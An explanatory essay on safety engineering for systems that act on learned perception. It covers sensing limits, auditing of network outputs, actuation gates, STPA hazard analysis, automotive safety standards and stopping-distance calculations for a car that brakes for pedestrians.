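# Safety of Cyber-Physical Systems That Use Learned Perception: Limits on Sensing, Audits of Inference and Gates on Action

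## Learned perception in a control loop, and three places to constrain it

In a cyber-physical system, software measures and acts on the physical world in a feedback loop. Anti-lock brakes, autopilots and factory robots are familiar examples. In many newer systems, the measuring depends on learned perception, meaning a component trained on data (usually a neural network) that turns sensor signals into estimates such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead". Cars and mobile robots act on such estimates, as do police cameras and border gates. *Rights-Based AI in Cyber–Physical Systems* (Niazi, Hassani and Lee, 2026) points out that part of what these cameras and gates control is a human population.

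Safety engineers can limit what such a system senses, make its inferences easier to check, and restrict which actions those inferences may trigger.

### The loop

A car that brakes for pedestrians senses the road with cameras that take many pictures a second. In the inference step, a neural network turns each picture into a list of objects, each with a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the action step, control software compares the distance to any person in the car's path with the distance the car needs to stop, and sets the brakes. Braking changes how far the car travels before the next picture, and so changes what that picture shows.

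Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write this loop in one line:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e)))

Here x is the true state of the world (positions, speeds, headings), and e is the environment, such as light, fog and rain. The perception component h turns both into an observation, the controller g turns the observation into a command, and f is the physics that produces the next state. The controller receives only the observation, which varies with e, and not x itself. A controller that would keep the car safe with perfect perception can therefore still drive it into someone, even when every component is working.

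A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop under firm braking of 7 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the system has about 26 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to detect her and begin braking. Missing her in a few scattered frames makes little difference, but if the system loses her for two seconds, the car will hit her.

### Why "pedestrian" troubles safety engineering

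Ordinary safety engineering starts from a specification. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles assumes that engineers can fully specify what each component should do and then verify each stage of the design against that specification. Engineers can do this for a brake valve, but Salay and colleagues doubt that they can do it for pedestrian recognition, and credit earlier work by Spanfelner and others with the suggestion that such functions may be "inherently unspecifiable". Rules can help, for example by rejecting candidates over nine feet tall, but no list of rules includes both a child behind a pram and a man carrying a sheet of plywood while excluding a shop mannequin. Developers use a set of training examples in place of the missing specification, and any such set is incomplete.

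In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty indoors, with a network that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. They call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write the specification, since testers then have little to test against. As a substitute, they use an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work, which in their case even includes a maximum walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. This narrows the scenes the network must handle but does not define what counts as a person.

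*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) calls the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states a "semantic gap". This gap leads to a kind of failure that older methods were not designed to find. ISO 26262 deals with component faults, such as a dead sensor. A later standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when everything works as built but a "triggering condition", such as low sun in the lens, exposes a limit of the design. Engineers can design around the triggering conditions they know, but they can only argue that few unknown ones remain. Burton and McDermid note that the standard gives no guidance on how few is acceptable. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists some that surfaced on real roads, including automated cars that got stuck in concrete and cars that failed to make way for emergency vehicles. Developers usually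 respond by adding a function for each gap they find, but there are always more rare cases.

Perception errors also vary with conditions. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) sorts the causes by whether they lie in the perceiver, the environment or the target; for the braking car these might be a dirty lens, a wet road at dusk and a dark coat. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the environment by training five detectors only on clear daytime street scenes, then testing them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For people, average precision (a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports absent ones) dropped by 9 to 13% in fog and by 35 to 49% at night. The detector with the best daylight scores found 55% of the labelled people by day and 36% at night.

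Those figures need some care because they come from single pictures, whereas a car gets many pictures of the same person. The study also deliberately left night scenes out of training, which a manufacturer would not do. The clear and adverse scenes came from two different datasets, so part of the drop may reflect a change of camera or city. The experiment still shows that a network's daylight score is a poor guide to what it will do after dark.

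Ideally, the network's confidence would fall along with its accuracy. A detector is calibrated when its confidence scores match its success rate, so that boxes with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns that calibration often breaks when conditions differ from those in training, and that a detector may then give high scores to wrong detections. Mahin and colleagues found that calibration depends heavily on the detector's design. For the detector DETR, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.44 in clear weather and rose to 0.58 at night. For three YOLO detectors, it stayed below 0.03 in every condition tested, including at night.

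The YOLO result is good news only for the boxes those detectors report, because this kind of calibration counts only reported boxes. A person without a box is not counted, so a detector can lose a third of its night-time performance on people and remain well calibrated. For a car deciding whether to keep driving, the road that appears empty matters most. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) identifies the underlying defect: standard detectors give no probability that an area without detections is empty, and a system that treats "no object" as "safe" is often overconfident.

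### Misses and false alarms

A miss (false negative) is a failure to report something real, and a false alarm (false positive) is a report of something absent. If the braking car fails to detect the pedestrian, it may hit her. If it brakes hard for a pedestrian who is not there, the driver behind may hit the car.

The second harm is well documented. In 2026 Hyundai recalled pickups and SUVs whose front-camera software could apply the brakes without cause. By late April the company had received 376 reports, including four rear-end crashes and four injuries (Consumer Reports, 2026). NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, has investigated a similar complaint about Daimler trucks, whose automatic braking may misidentify an object and stop the truck unexpectedly. NHTSA's summary lists 347 incidents. The danger to following traffic is the same whether or not a neural network caused the error.

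The relative seriousness of false alarms and misses depends on how the system is used. When a face-recognition system sends police officers towards a suspect, a false alarm can lead them to stop an innocent person, so a designer may accept many misses to avoid false alarms.

For any given detector, raising the confidence threshold, the score below which software discards a box, reduces false alarms but increases misses. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) make this tradeoff explicit in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. Suppose a designer would accept λ false alarms to avoid one miss, and a box has probability p of being a real object. The expected loss, measured in false alarms, is λp if the software discards the box and 1 − p if it keeps it. The software should therefore keep the box when λp ≥ 1 − p, or equivalently when p ≥ 1/(1 + λ). A designer who would accept 9 false alarms to avoid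 a miss should keep every box with at least a 10% chance of being real. At 99 false alarms, the threshold falls to 1%.

The trade-off between missed objects and false alarms is worse at night. Taylor and colleagues set a limit of 20% on the share of objects one detector could miss. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36% at night. Separate night thresholds brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car could not brake for all of those, so a later component would have to filter them.

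Combining several pictures lowers the chance of missing a person, but by less than a simple calculation suggests. On a deliberately hard test set, Kurzidem and colleagues' detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, about 25%. If the system overlooks a person only when it misses them in nine pictures in a row, the probability falls to 0.25⁹, or about four in a million, which is below the figure of one in 100,000 that they took from the safety standards. They note that this works only if the errors are independent. A worker crouching to tie a shoe looks much the same in all nine pictures, and a network that fails on the first will probably fail on the rest. They do not mention that the standard's figure is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. At ten pictures a second, an hour contains 4,000 groups of nine, so even with independent errors, the system would miss a person in view throughout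 in all nine pictures of a group about 0.016 times an hour, over a thousand times the limit.

### The three constraints on the braking car

**Sensing scope** is the range, conditions and objects for which engineers can rely on perception, or for which someone has permitted it to operate. These two meanings are easy to confuse.

One place to constrain the system is its competence, meaning what the sensor and network can reliably detect. Suppose tests show that it reliably detects pedestrians on unlit roads only up to 30 metres away. The car can stop within that distance at 50 km/h, but at 80 km/h braking alone takes about 35 metres. On unlit roads, the system must therefore keep to a speed at which it can stop within 30 metres or hand over to the driver.

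The other question is permission. The same camera records faces and number plates, and a law or company rule might let the car detect that someone is in the road but forbid it to identify her or store her picture. Better engineering does not settle this question, because a camera that can identify every passer-by without error may still not be permitted to. Permission also does not ensure that a car filming a dark lane can make out anyone in it.

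**Inference auditability** is the degree to which people or other software can check a perception output from records and tests, either while the system runs or afterwards. While a car is moving, a monitor might compare the camera's list of objects with radar, or notice that a pedestrian present in ten pictures is missing from the eleventh. After a crash, an investigator would want to know whether the network failed to detect a pedestrian at all or detected her with a score of 0.3 that the threshold then discarded, because the two defects need different repairs. Taylor and colleagues observe that a miss "leaves no trace at run time". It also leaves no trace in a log that holds only the network's final detections, since the log would look the same if the road had been empty. To audit a miss, the investigator needs the recorded pictures or data from a second sensor.

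**An actuation gate** is a mechanism between inference and action that blocks, limits, replaces or forces a command under stated conditions. In the braking car, a gate might block an emergency stop at motorway speed unless radar confirms the object, or limit how long the brakes stay on after the detection disappears. It might also replace a planned swerve with braking in lane, or force full braking once the gap to an obstacle shrinks to the stopping distance, whatever the planning software commands. The first two gates guard mainly against false alarms. Forced braking guards against a bad plan, but it protects against a missed obstacle only if its distance reading comes from a source other than the network that missed it.

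Kurzidem and colleagues' robot arm is easier to keep safe than a car in traffic, because the arm is safe when stationary. The car has no equivalent safe state, because it continues at 50 km/h if its controller does nothing, and a sudden stop can also cause a crash.

### Where the formula comes from

Niazi and colleagues use the three terms together in a June 2026 article on public-sector systems such as live facial recognition and biometric border checks. They want agencies to treat legal rights as conditions that the control loop must enforce, and they borrow their method from STPA, a hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control. Their template for an assurance case (a structured argument linking a safety claim to its evidence) includes a step that breaks rights down into control constraints, listed in parentheses as "sensing scope, inference auditability, and actuation gates".

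Their emphasis differs from a car engineer's. They use "scope" mostly to mean permission, that is, where an agency may switch the cameras on and whom it may put on a watchlist. Their gate allows an intrusive action only if its legal preconditions hold and the system has recorded them, so it mainly holds action back, whereas a gate in a car must sometimes force it. The list of constraints also leaves out feedback, which is the central problem in one of their case studies, a police list of people at risk of involvement in shootings. Extra police attention generates the records that later seem to justify it.

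These techniques are older than the terms for them. ISO 21448 includes restricting the operating conditions among its remedies. In 2017 Salay and colleagues recommended redundant pedestrian recognisers, trained on different data, whose disagreement would reveal a likely error. This audits inference as the car drives. They also recommended a gate, in the form of a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviours from which the learned component must choose. They reasoned that more training data alone is unlikely to bring the error rate low enough where safety demands are high, which is still true.

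Claims about these constraints need different kinds of evidence. A proof can cover every speed and distance in a model of braking, but it must assume the size of the perception error. A track test runs the real network, but only on a dummy in a few lighting conditions. Crash and fleet records include situations that nobody planned for, though only after they have happened. Courts decide whether an agency may point a camera at a street at all.

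## What hazard analysis finds before a system is built

Engineers can begin a hazard analysis before there is anything to test, because it requires only a description of the design. The analysis lists ways the design could hurt someone and conditions that would prevent that harm. Its value depends on whether the list includes the important dangers, because the analysis doesn't measure anything.

### Accidents as failures of control

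NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the lander's software shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The software was meant to stop the engines at touchdown, which it detected through very sensitive sensors on the legs, but the legs set off those sensors when they unfolded. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the case in their handbook of hazard analysis as an example of an accident in which no component failed. The legs were known to produce such signals, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements.

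Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, explains such accidents with her model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. Software, drivers, companies and regulators all have to keep a system's behaviour within limits, and an accident happens when their control is inadequate. Control can fail because a part breaks or because a working part acts on an inaccurate representation of the world. The second cause matters most for learned perception.

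Older methods divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, without feedback between them. The braking car does not meet that condition, since braking changes the next picture. Leveson and Thomas instead propose STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a procedure that applies STAMP to a design.

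### The braking car, step by step

An STPA begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned are unwilling to accept. For the car that brakes for pedestrians, two losses are enough: death or injury to someone on the road ahead (L1), and death or injury to someone in the car or in the traffic behind it (L2). The handbook allows any kind of loss, including a leak of sensitive information, so an analyst could add the misuse of pictures of passers-by. The same analysis would then produce limits on what the car may record as well as limits on its speed.

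Next come hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and that the designers want to prevent. The car has two:

- H1: The car is closer to a person in its path than its stopping distance.
- H2: The car brakes hard on a clear road.

This list leaves out "camera failure" because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes other causes easy to overlook. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, so the car must keep at least its stopping distance from any person in its path, and it must not brake hard on a clear road. No car can always satisfy the first constraint, because a child may run out five metres ahead. The handbook therefore also provides for constraints that apply once a hazard has occurred. If someone is already too close, the car must detect this and slow down as much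 as it can.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram showing what each person or component controls and what feedback it receives. In this car, the braking software commands the brakes, and the brakes slow the car. The camera and the neural network supply the feedback. A gate between the software and the brakes blocks emergency braking that radar does not confirm. The driver can override the software. Higher in the structure, the manufacturer sets the network's confidence threshold, and the regulator can order a recall. Each controller has what Leveson and Thomas call a process model, its stored picture of what it controls. The braking software's process model is mostly the network's list of objects, so an error by the network becomes an error in the picture the software acts on.

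The analyst then uses the diagram to check each command for unsafe control actions. A command can lead to a hazard in four ways: the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Here is an example of each for the brake command.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint on the software |
|---|---|---|---|
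| Withheld | The software does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path | H1 | Brake whenever a pedestrian is in the path |
| Given needlessly | The software brakes hard when the path is clear | H2 | Do not brake hard when the path is clear |
| Late | At 50 km/h, the software brakes more than 1.9 seconds after a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead | H1 | Brake within 1.9 seconds |
| Released too soon | The software releases the brakes while the car is moving and the pedestrian is still in its path | H1 | Hold the brakes until the car stops or the path is clear |

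Small timing errors have serious consequences here. If the software brakes half a second after the 1.9-second deadline, the car hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h. If it brakes at the deadline but releases the brakes after one second, perhaps because the network fails to detect her in a few frames, the car is then about 3.4 metres from her and still travelling at 25 km/h.

Two of the handbook's rules are especially useful for learned perception. The first is that an unsafe control action must describe the true state of the world, not the controller's estimate of it. The analyst therefore writes "when a pedestrian is in the path", never "when the network reports an empty road", and has to explain the wrong report separately. The second is that the analyst must list an unsafe control action even if there is a safeguard elsewhere in the design. For example, the table must include a failure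 to brake for a pedestrian even though an attentive driver might prevent the collision.

### Three ways to lose the brake

In the last step, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe control action to the scenarios that could produce it. The withheld brake has many possible causes, three of which correspond to the three places where engineers can constrain the system.

The pedestrian may have been outside the sensing scope. For example, at 80 km/h on an unlit road, the car needs 35 metres to stop but reliably detects people only within 30. A better label would not have helped then. The car's speed on unlit roads must be limited so that it can always stop within 30 metres. If detecting her and building up brake pressure together take half a second, the limit is about 62 km/h.

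Alternatively, the camera had a clear view of her, but the network classified her as a roadside post, which the planning software treats as stationary. A lower speed would not reliably prevent the collision, because the label might stay wrong until impact. The system lacks a check on the inference. It must compare the network's list with a separate measurement of whether the path is free, such as one from radar, and slow down when the two conflict. It must also record both so that an investigator can find out which was wrong.

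In the remaining case, the network detected her and the software commanded the brakes, but the gate suppressed the command because radar had not confirmed an object. The braking software itself did nothing unsafe. Leveson and Thomas put such cases in a separate class of scenario, in which a correct command never takes effect, and give a real example. Aircraft software blocks the thrust reversers in flight because deploying them then is dangerous. When a Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not trigger, so the software kept the reversers shut. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, raised engine power, and the aircraft sped up and hit an embankment.

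For the car, the constraint is that the gate may block emergency braking only when a second sensor positively shows a clear path, not merely when that sensor fails to confirm an obstacle. The gate was there to prevent needless braking, but this constraint will make it let more false alarms through. The analysis has exposed a conflict between H1 and H2 but does not provide a way to settle it.

### Hazards with no broken part

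The two best-known older methods would have had trouble with all three scenarios. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the components, consider how each can fail and trace the effects. In fault tree analysis, they start from the accident and work down through combinations of events, joined by AND and OR, to failures whose probabilities they can estimate. Either method will find a dead camera or a stuck brake valve. But in the scenarios above, the camera, the network and the gate all worked as built. An analyst can add "network misses pedestrian" to a fault tree as if it were a failure, but must then estimate a probability that changes with the light and the pedestrian's clothing and posture.

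ISO 26262 has the same focus on malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how strict the development process must be. This scheme does not cover glare, because a camera blinded by low sun is not malfunctioning, and neither is a network that reports no pedestrian in a white image. ISO 21448 covers such cases by having engineers look for triggering conditions like glare and for the weaknesses in the intended design that they expose.

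Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, show how the standards divide the causes of a single hazard. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic faults, ISO 21448 covers insufficient sensors and gaps in the specification, and the newer ISO/PAS 8800 covers weaknesses specific to trained models. In their hypothetical example, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The weakness is that the car cannot predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. It results from a gap in the specification, which does not cover hidden areas. The triggering condition is that someone is standing in one.

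No test of detection accuracy would have found this, since nobody can detect a person behind a van. The hazardous behaviour in the example is driving past too fast to slow down in time. Nolte and colleagues first analyse the car's behaviour and then derive the requirement that the network's training data contain labelled hidden areas. They note that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes such an analysis but gives no specific method for connecting it to the trained model. STPA could supply the analysis, because it too defines hazards without regard to their cause.

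Safety standards cover neural networks unevenly. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, point out that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions neural networks. They checked eight standards and technical reports, and the EU's AI Act, for coverage of five known weaknesses: poor generalisation to new scenes, heavy demand for computing power, lack of explainability, physically implausible outputs and lack of robustness to disturbed inputs. By their count, ISO 26262 covers none of the five, while UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, covers them all.

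### Adapting the method to learned components

"The network is wrong" is too vague an entry for a hazard analysis. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) made an early attempt to be more exact by adapting HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which analysts apply guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to the flow in a pipe. They applied such words to the flow of information from perception to decision-making. "No" meant a missed object, "as well as" an object that is not there, and "other than" a wrong label. They added "intermittent" for an object that appears in only some pictures or whose label keeps changing. Molloy and McDermid drew examples of the guide words "late" and "intermittent" from the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

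Their examples also show that only some perception errors are hazardous. One Tesla displayed a cloud as a crossing truck, which they judged unlikely to be dangerous because the phantom truck would vanish as the car drove on. Another displayed the moon as an amber traffic light, which could be dangerous if the car slowed and a following driver did not expect it. Applied to a radar's distance reading, the guide word "reverse" gives a target at a negative distance, which is impossible, so the system should be required to detect and reject such values. Molloy and McDermid thought STPA suitable for the whole vehicle but preferred guide words for sensing, which is mainly information processing. The two work well together because the guide words identify perception errors and STPA shows which of them matter for a given command. In 2022 Molloy and McDermid had only begun to try their method, on a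 small delivery robot.

Pavlitska and colleagues started from five weaknesses of the network instead of its individual errors. For each weakness, they combined the ISO 26262 ratings with a parallel analysis of deliberate attacks. They rated poor generalisation and lack of robustness as high risks in the attack analysis, because an unfamiliar object or a crafted sticker can make a network overlook an obstacle. They judged that lack of explainability was not directly hazardous, but it hides failures from the people who validate the system and makes stealthy attacks harder to trace. This is a reason to audit inferences even when the audit itself prevents no crash.

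The ratings are the authors' own judgment, as they say, and no incident data or expert panel supports them. The milder controllability rating they gave implausible outputs, such as false obstacles, looks doubtful. They reasoned that the driver can possibly regain control, but their study covers automation levels 3 and 4, at which the driver may be doing something else.

STPA is harder to apply when a single network handles both perception and control. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated delivery drone that had learned to fly by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Its network turns sensor readings directly into flight commands, so there is no object list to inspect and no separate "avoid" command to analyse. They split the mission into phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, landing), treated "avoid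 the obstacle" as if it were a command, and wrote one unsafe control action of each type for it. They then looked for loss scenarios by flying the drone past a tree repeatedly while increasing the wind.

In calm air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second, the drone got past the tree on every flight. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees in calm air, the rate was 90%. The most useful finding was that, with one tree and no wind, the drone succeeded in all 20 flights but still came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. The success rate alone would not have shown this, but the analysts found it because they had listed a breach of minimum separation as a separate hazard.

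The data from Senczyszyn and colleagues do not support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. The drone broke the separation constraint without wind, and at the proposed limit it failed one flight in 20. Twenty flights are also very few, since a drone that failed one flight in ten would have about a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row. They planned further training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for later work.

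Cost is another obstacle, particularly for developers with no training in safety engineering. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, to do much of the work under human supervision. They analysed a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 groups of affected people, they identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One result was that the assistant might recommend trails during hazardous conditions, a physical danger they say they would not otherwise have anticipated.

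Hong and colleagues then designed controllers, meaning anything that enforces a constraint, for three of the 50 hazards, and analysed those controllers in the same way. One was a dashboard for monitoring the assistant's performance. The second analysis showed that nothing in the design ensured an operator would look at the dashboard, or keep looking after a long run of alerts. Any component that engineers add for safety, including the gate in the braking car, needs its own row in the table of unsafe control actions. Listing hazards takes little effort, but choosing among them takes more work as the list grows. Leveson and Thomas suggest regrouping when an analysis has more than about seven to ten system-level hazards, and Hong and colleagues had to choose three from 50.

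In medicine, the method has mostly revealed problems of timing and coordination. MammoBot is a prototype with two robot arms that hold up patients who lack the strength to keep still for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot do this because of the radiation. The robot tracks the patient's posture with thermal sensors, which its designers chose over ordinary cameras to protect patients' privacy. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) mapped the procedure with clinicians and patient representatives, then applied STPA together with a guide-word method for software. Many of the hazards they found came from premature or badly timed actions, or from people or software misreading the state of the system, rather than from component failure.

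The resulting requirements make the system depend less on people getting the timing right. MammoBot's design already had such gates. The arms may move and the X-ray may fire only after checks on the patient's posture and the system's readiness, and only with the radiographer's approval. The patient can also stop the arms by voice. Stopping is more complicated than for a factory robot because the arms are holding the patient up. The designers therefore distinguish a protective stop, which halts movement while the system keeps monitoring the patient, from an emergency stop, which disables the motors.

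### Do different analysts find the same hazards?

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They also report that in some comparisons the analysts did not know an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. Such comparisons would be the best kind of evidence, but the handbook gives no details and refers readers to workshop presentations.

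Other comparisons are less one-sided. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system, which is much like the braking car, and got similar results. This contradicts the claim that STPA always finds many more hazards. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when a system's functions go wrong, and concluded that STPA was the better choice for systems made of several interacting parts.

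Two studies scored the risks analysts identified against a benchmark, counting hits and false alarms. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme had four analysts each apply a different method. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate. With only one analyst per method, however, STPA may have done well because its analyst was more skilled. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics* (2022) also examined whether analysts got the same results when they repeated their work. STPA identified the most risks of the three methods tested, but all three had only weak to moderate reliability and validity.

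A companion method called CAST applies STAMP to past accidents, which ought to be easier than finding hazards in advance. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme compared CAST and two other methods with an expert's analysis and found the validity of all three unsatisfactory.

On this evidence, STPA is probably at least as good as the alternatives, and better where the danger lies in interactions between parts, though its advantage is smaller and less certain than the handbook suggests. If the same analyst can produce a noticeably different list the second time, a single STPA by a single team is weak support for the claim that a design has no other serious hazards. A manufacturer would do better to have two teams work separately and then closely examine whatever only one of them found.

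### Probabilities, completeness and surprise

STPA does not estimate probabilities. The table for the braking car lists failing to brake when needed alongside braking needlessly, without indicating which is more likely. Leveson and Thomas say this is deliberate. STPA is a worst-case method, and in their view software and human behaviour do not follow the stable random patterns that a failure probability assumes. They cite an aircraft battery whose maker had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

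The reply works against false precision, but engineers still need numbers to decide how readily the gate should block the brakes. They need to know how often radar fails to confirm a real pedestrian and how often the network reports an object that isn't there. They can use STPA to identify which quantities matter, but they have to measure them by other means. Senczyszyn and colleagues did this when they turned an unsafe control action into a success rate at each wind speed.

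An analyst also cannot prove that the list is complete. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. This is logically plausible, because a command is either absent or present, and a present command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the proof covers only the types. The analyst still has to think of the contexts, such as a pedestrian carrying a sheet of plywood, and of the causes. The handbook's worked list of reasons why an aircraft's brakes might not receive a touchdown signal is open-ended, with "Etc." as its last entry.

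Defenders of STPA can answer that no other method for open environments is complete either, and that STPA at least lets a reviewer trace each constraint back to a loss and see what the analysts considered. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their version may miss rare cases however systematic the testing. The analysis is even less complete than usual for learned perception, since nobody can list everything a pedestrian might look like. A constraint on occupied space ("slow down if anything is in the path") avoids part of the problem because it does not depend on such a list.

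Harel (2026) objects in *STPD* that STPA fixes its scenarios at design time, although systems with learned components and their surroundings keep changing. He adds that analysts cannot work through every possible state because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. He proposes having the system check, while it runs, that all its parts are operating under the same planned scenario. If it cannot determine which scenario applies, it switches to a safe mode that allows only conservative actions.

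Medical devices show that the worry is realistic. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies a security version of STPA to five FDA-cleared devices with learned components. They point out that patients and clinics often complete such systems after purchase. An insulin-dosing model may receive its readings from another company's glucose meter through the patient's phone, a combination the model's developer may never have tested. False readings can lead a sound model to recommend a harmful dose.

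STPA can continue after the product ships, which partly answers Harel. Leveson and Thomas describe it as iterative and recommend using its scenarios to choose warning signs to watch for in operation. Nolte and colleagues want manufacturers to monitor cars in the field and, in severe cases, to ground the fleet when a design assumption turns out to be false. Harel's run-time checks go further, but he concedes that they make the analysis considerably more complex. They also require a safe mode that the system can switch to. A trail-recommending assistant can decline to answer, but a car at 80 km/h on an unlit road has to keep steering and braking with the same sensors that a check has just flagged as unreliable.

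## Calculations and proofs of what perception must deliver

A hazard analysis produces rules such as "brake whenever a pedestrian is in the path", but it does not specify how far away the car must detect the pedestrian or how wrong its distance estimate may be. Engineers can calculate the required detection distance with elementary mechanics. To establish how much error is allowable, they need a proof about the whole control loop, in which they replace the neural network with a bound on its errors.

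### Visible range as a speed limit

During a delay of t seconds, while the network detects a pedestrian and the brakes build up pressure, a car at speed v travels v·t metres. If it then slows at a metres per second squared, it needs another v²/(2a) metres to stop:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², this comes to 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres. The car may drive at 20 m/s only where it reliably detects people at least that far ahead. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed for a detection range R:

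v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − a·t

If fog cuts reliable detection to 25 metres, the highest safe speed falls to about 14.6 m/s. A car that stays at 20 m/s has only 15 metres left when its brakes take hold. It hits the pedestrian at 14.8 m/s, which is nearly three times the 5.4 m/s by which it exceeded the safe speed.

The highest safe speed depends as much on the road's grip as on fog. The table gives this speed for a half-second delay on a road with good grip (braking at 6 m/s²) and on a slippery one (3 m/s²).

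| Reliable detection range | Good grip | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 24.0 m/s (86 km/h) | 17.5 m/s (63 km/h) |
| 43.3 m | 20.0 m/s (72 km/h) | 14.7 m/s (53 km/h) |
| 25 m | 14.6 m/s (52 km/h) | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) |
| 10 m | 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) | 6.4 m/s (23 km/h) |

Engineers have to decide what "reliable" means in the formula. A detector's success rate falls gradually with distance, so they choose a rate and take R as the greatest distance at which the detector still achieves it. The delay is also partly their choice. If they reduce false alarms by waiting for two further pictures to confirm a detection, at ten pictures a second, the delay grows to 0.7 seconds and the highest safe speed in the fog drops from 14.6 to 13.6 m/s.

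A hedge on the inside of a bend also limits how far the camera can see. If the bend has a radius of r metres and the hedge is m metres from the camera's path, the camera can see about √(8rm) metres along the road. With a radius of 100 metres and a hedge 2 metres away, it can see 40 metres, which limits the car to 19.1 m/s even in clear air.

Parked vehicles need a different calculation, because someone can step out from behind a van when the car is only 3 metres away. Suppose she has to cross a gap of g metres between the van and the car's path, at w metres per second. She takes g/w seconds, and the car takes t + v/a seconds to stop. The car will be stationary before she reaches its path if

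v ≤ a·(g/w − t)

With a 2-metre gap and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the limit is 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h. Steering a metre further out raises it to 8.25 m/s. If a child runs out at twice walking speed, the limit for the 2-metre gap falls to 0.75 m/s, which is too slow to drive past every parked van. Any practical speed on such a street therefore depends on a judgment about how likely a child is to run out, which can't be calculated from mechanics.

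### The operational design domain

Engineers record limits like these in the operational design domain, which is usually a list of attributes with permitted values. A British specification, PAS 1883 (2020), sorts the attributes into scenery (road types and junctions), environmental conditions (weather and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the car's own speed).

The domain has to give the permitted speed as a function of visibility and grip, because a list of separate ranges can allow unsafe combinations. For example, "up to 20 m/s" and "visibility of at least 25 metres" together permit the collision at 14.8 m/s.

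A car can detect that it is leaving its domain by measuring some conditions directly, such as darkness or its own speed, and looking up others, such as the road type, on a map. It can also track how far away it first detects objects. If other vehicles first appear at 25 metres instead of the usual 80, its detection range has shrunk. On an empty road, this method works only if the map lists signs that should already be in view.

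Slowing down also takes time. A car that enters a fog bank at 20 m/s, reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² travels about 26 metres before slowing to 14.6 m/s. Over that distance, it could not stop in time for a person at the edge of its range. It needs to start slowing while visibility is still adequate. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's visibility alerts also concerns the timing of such reactions.

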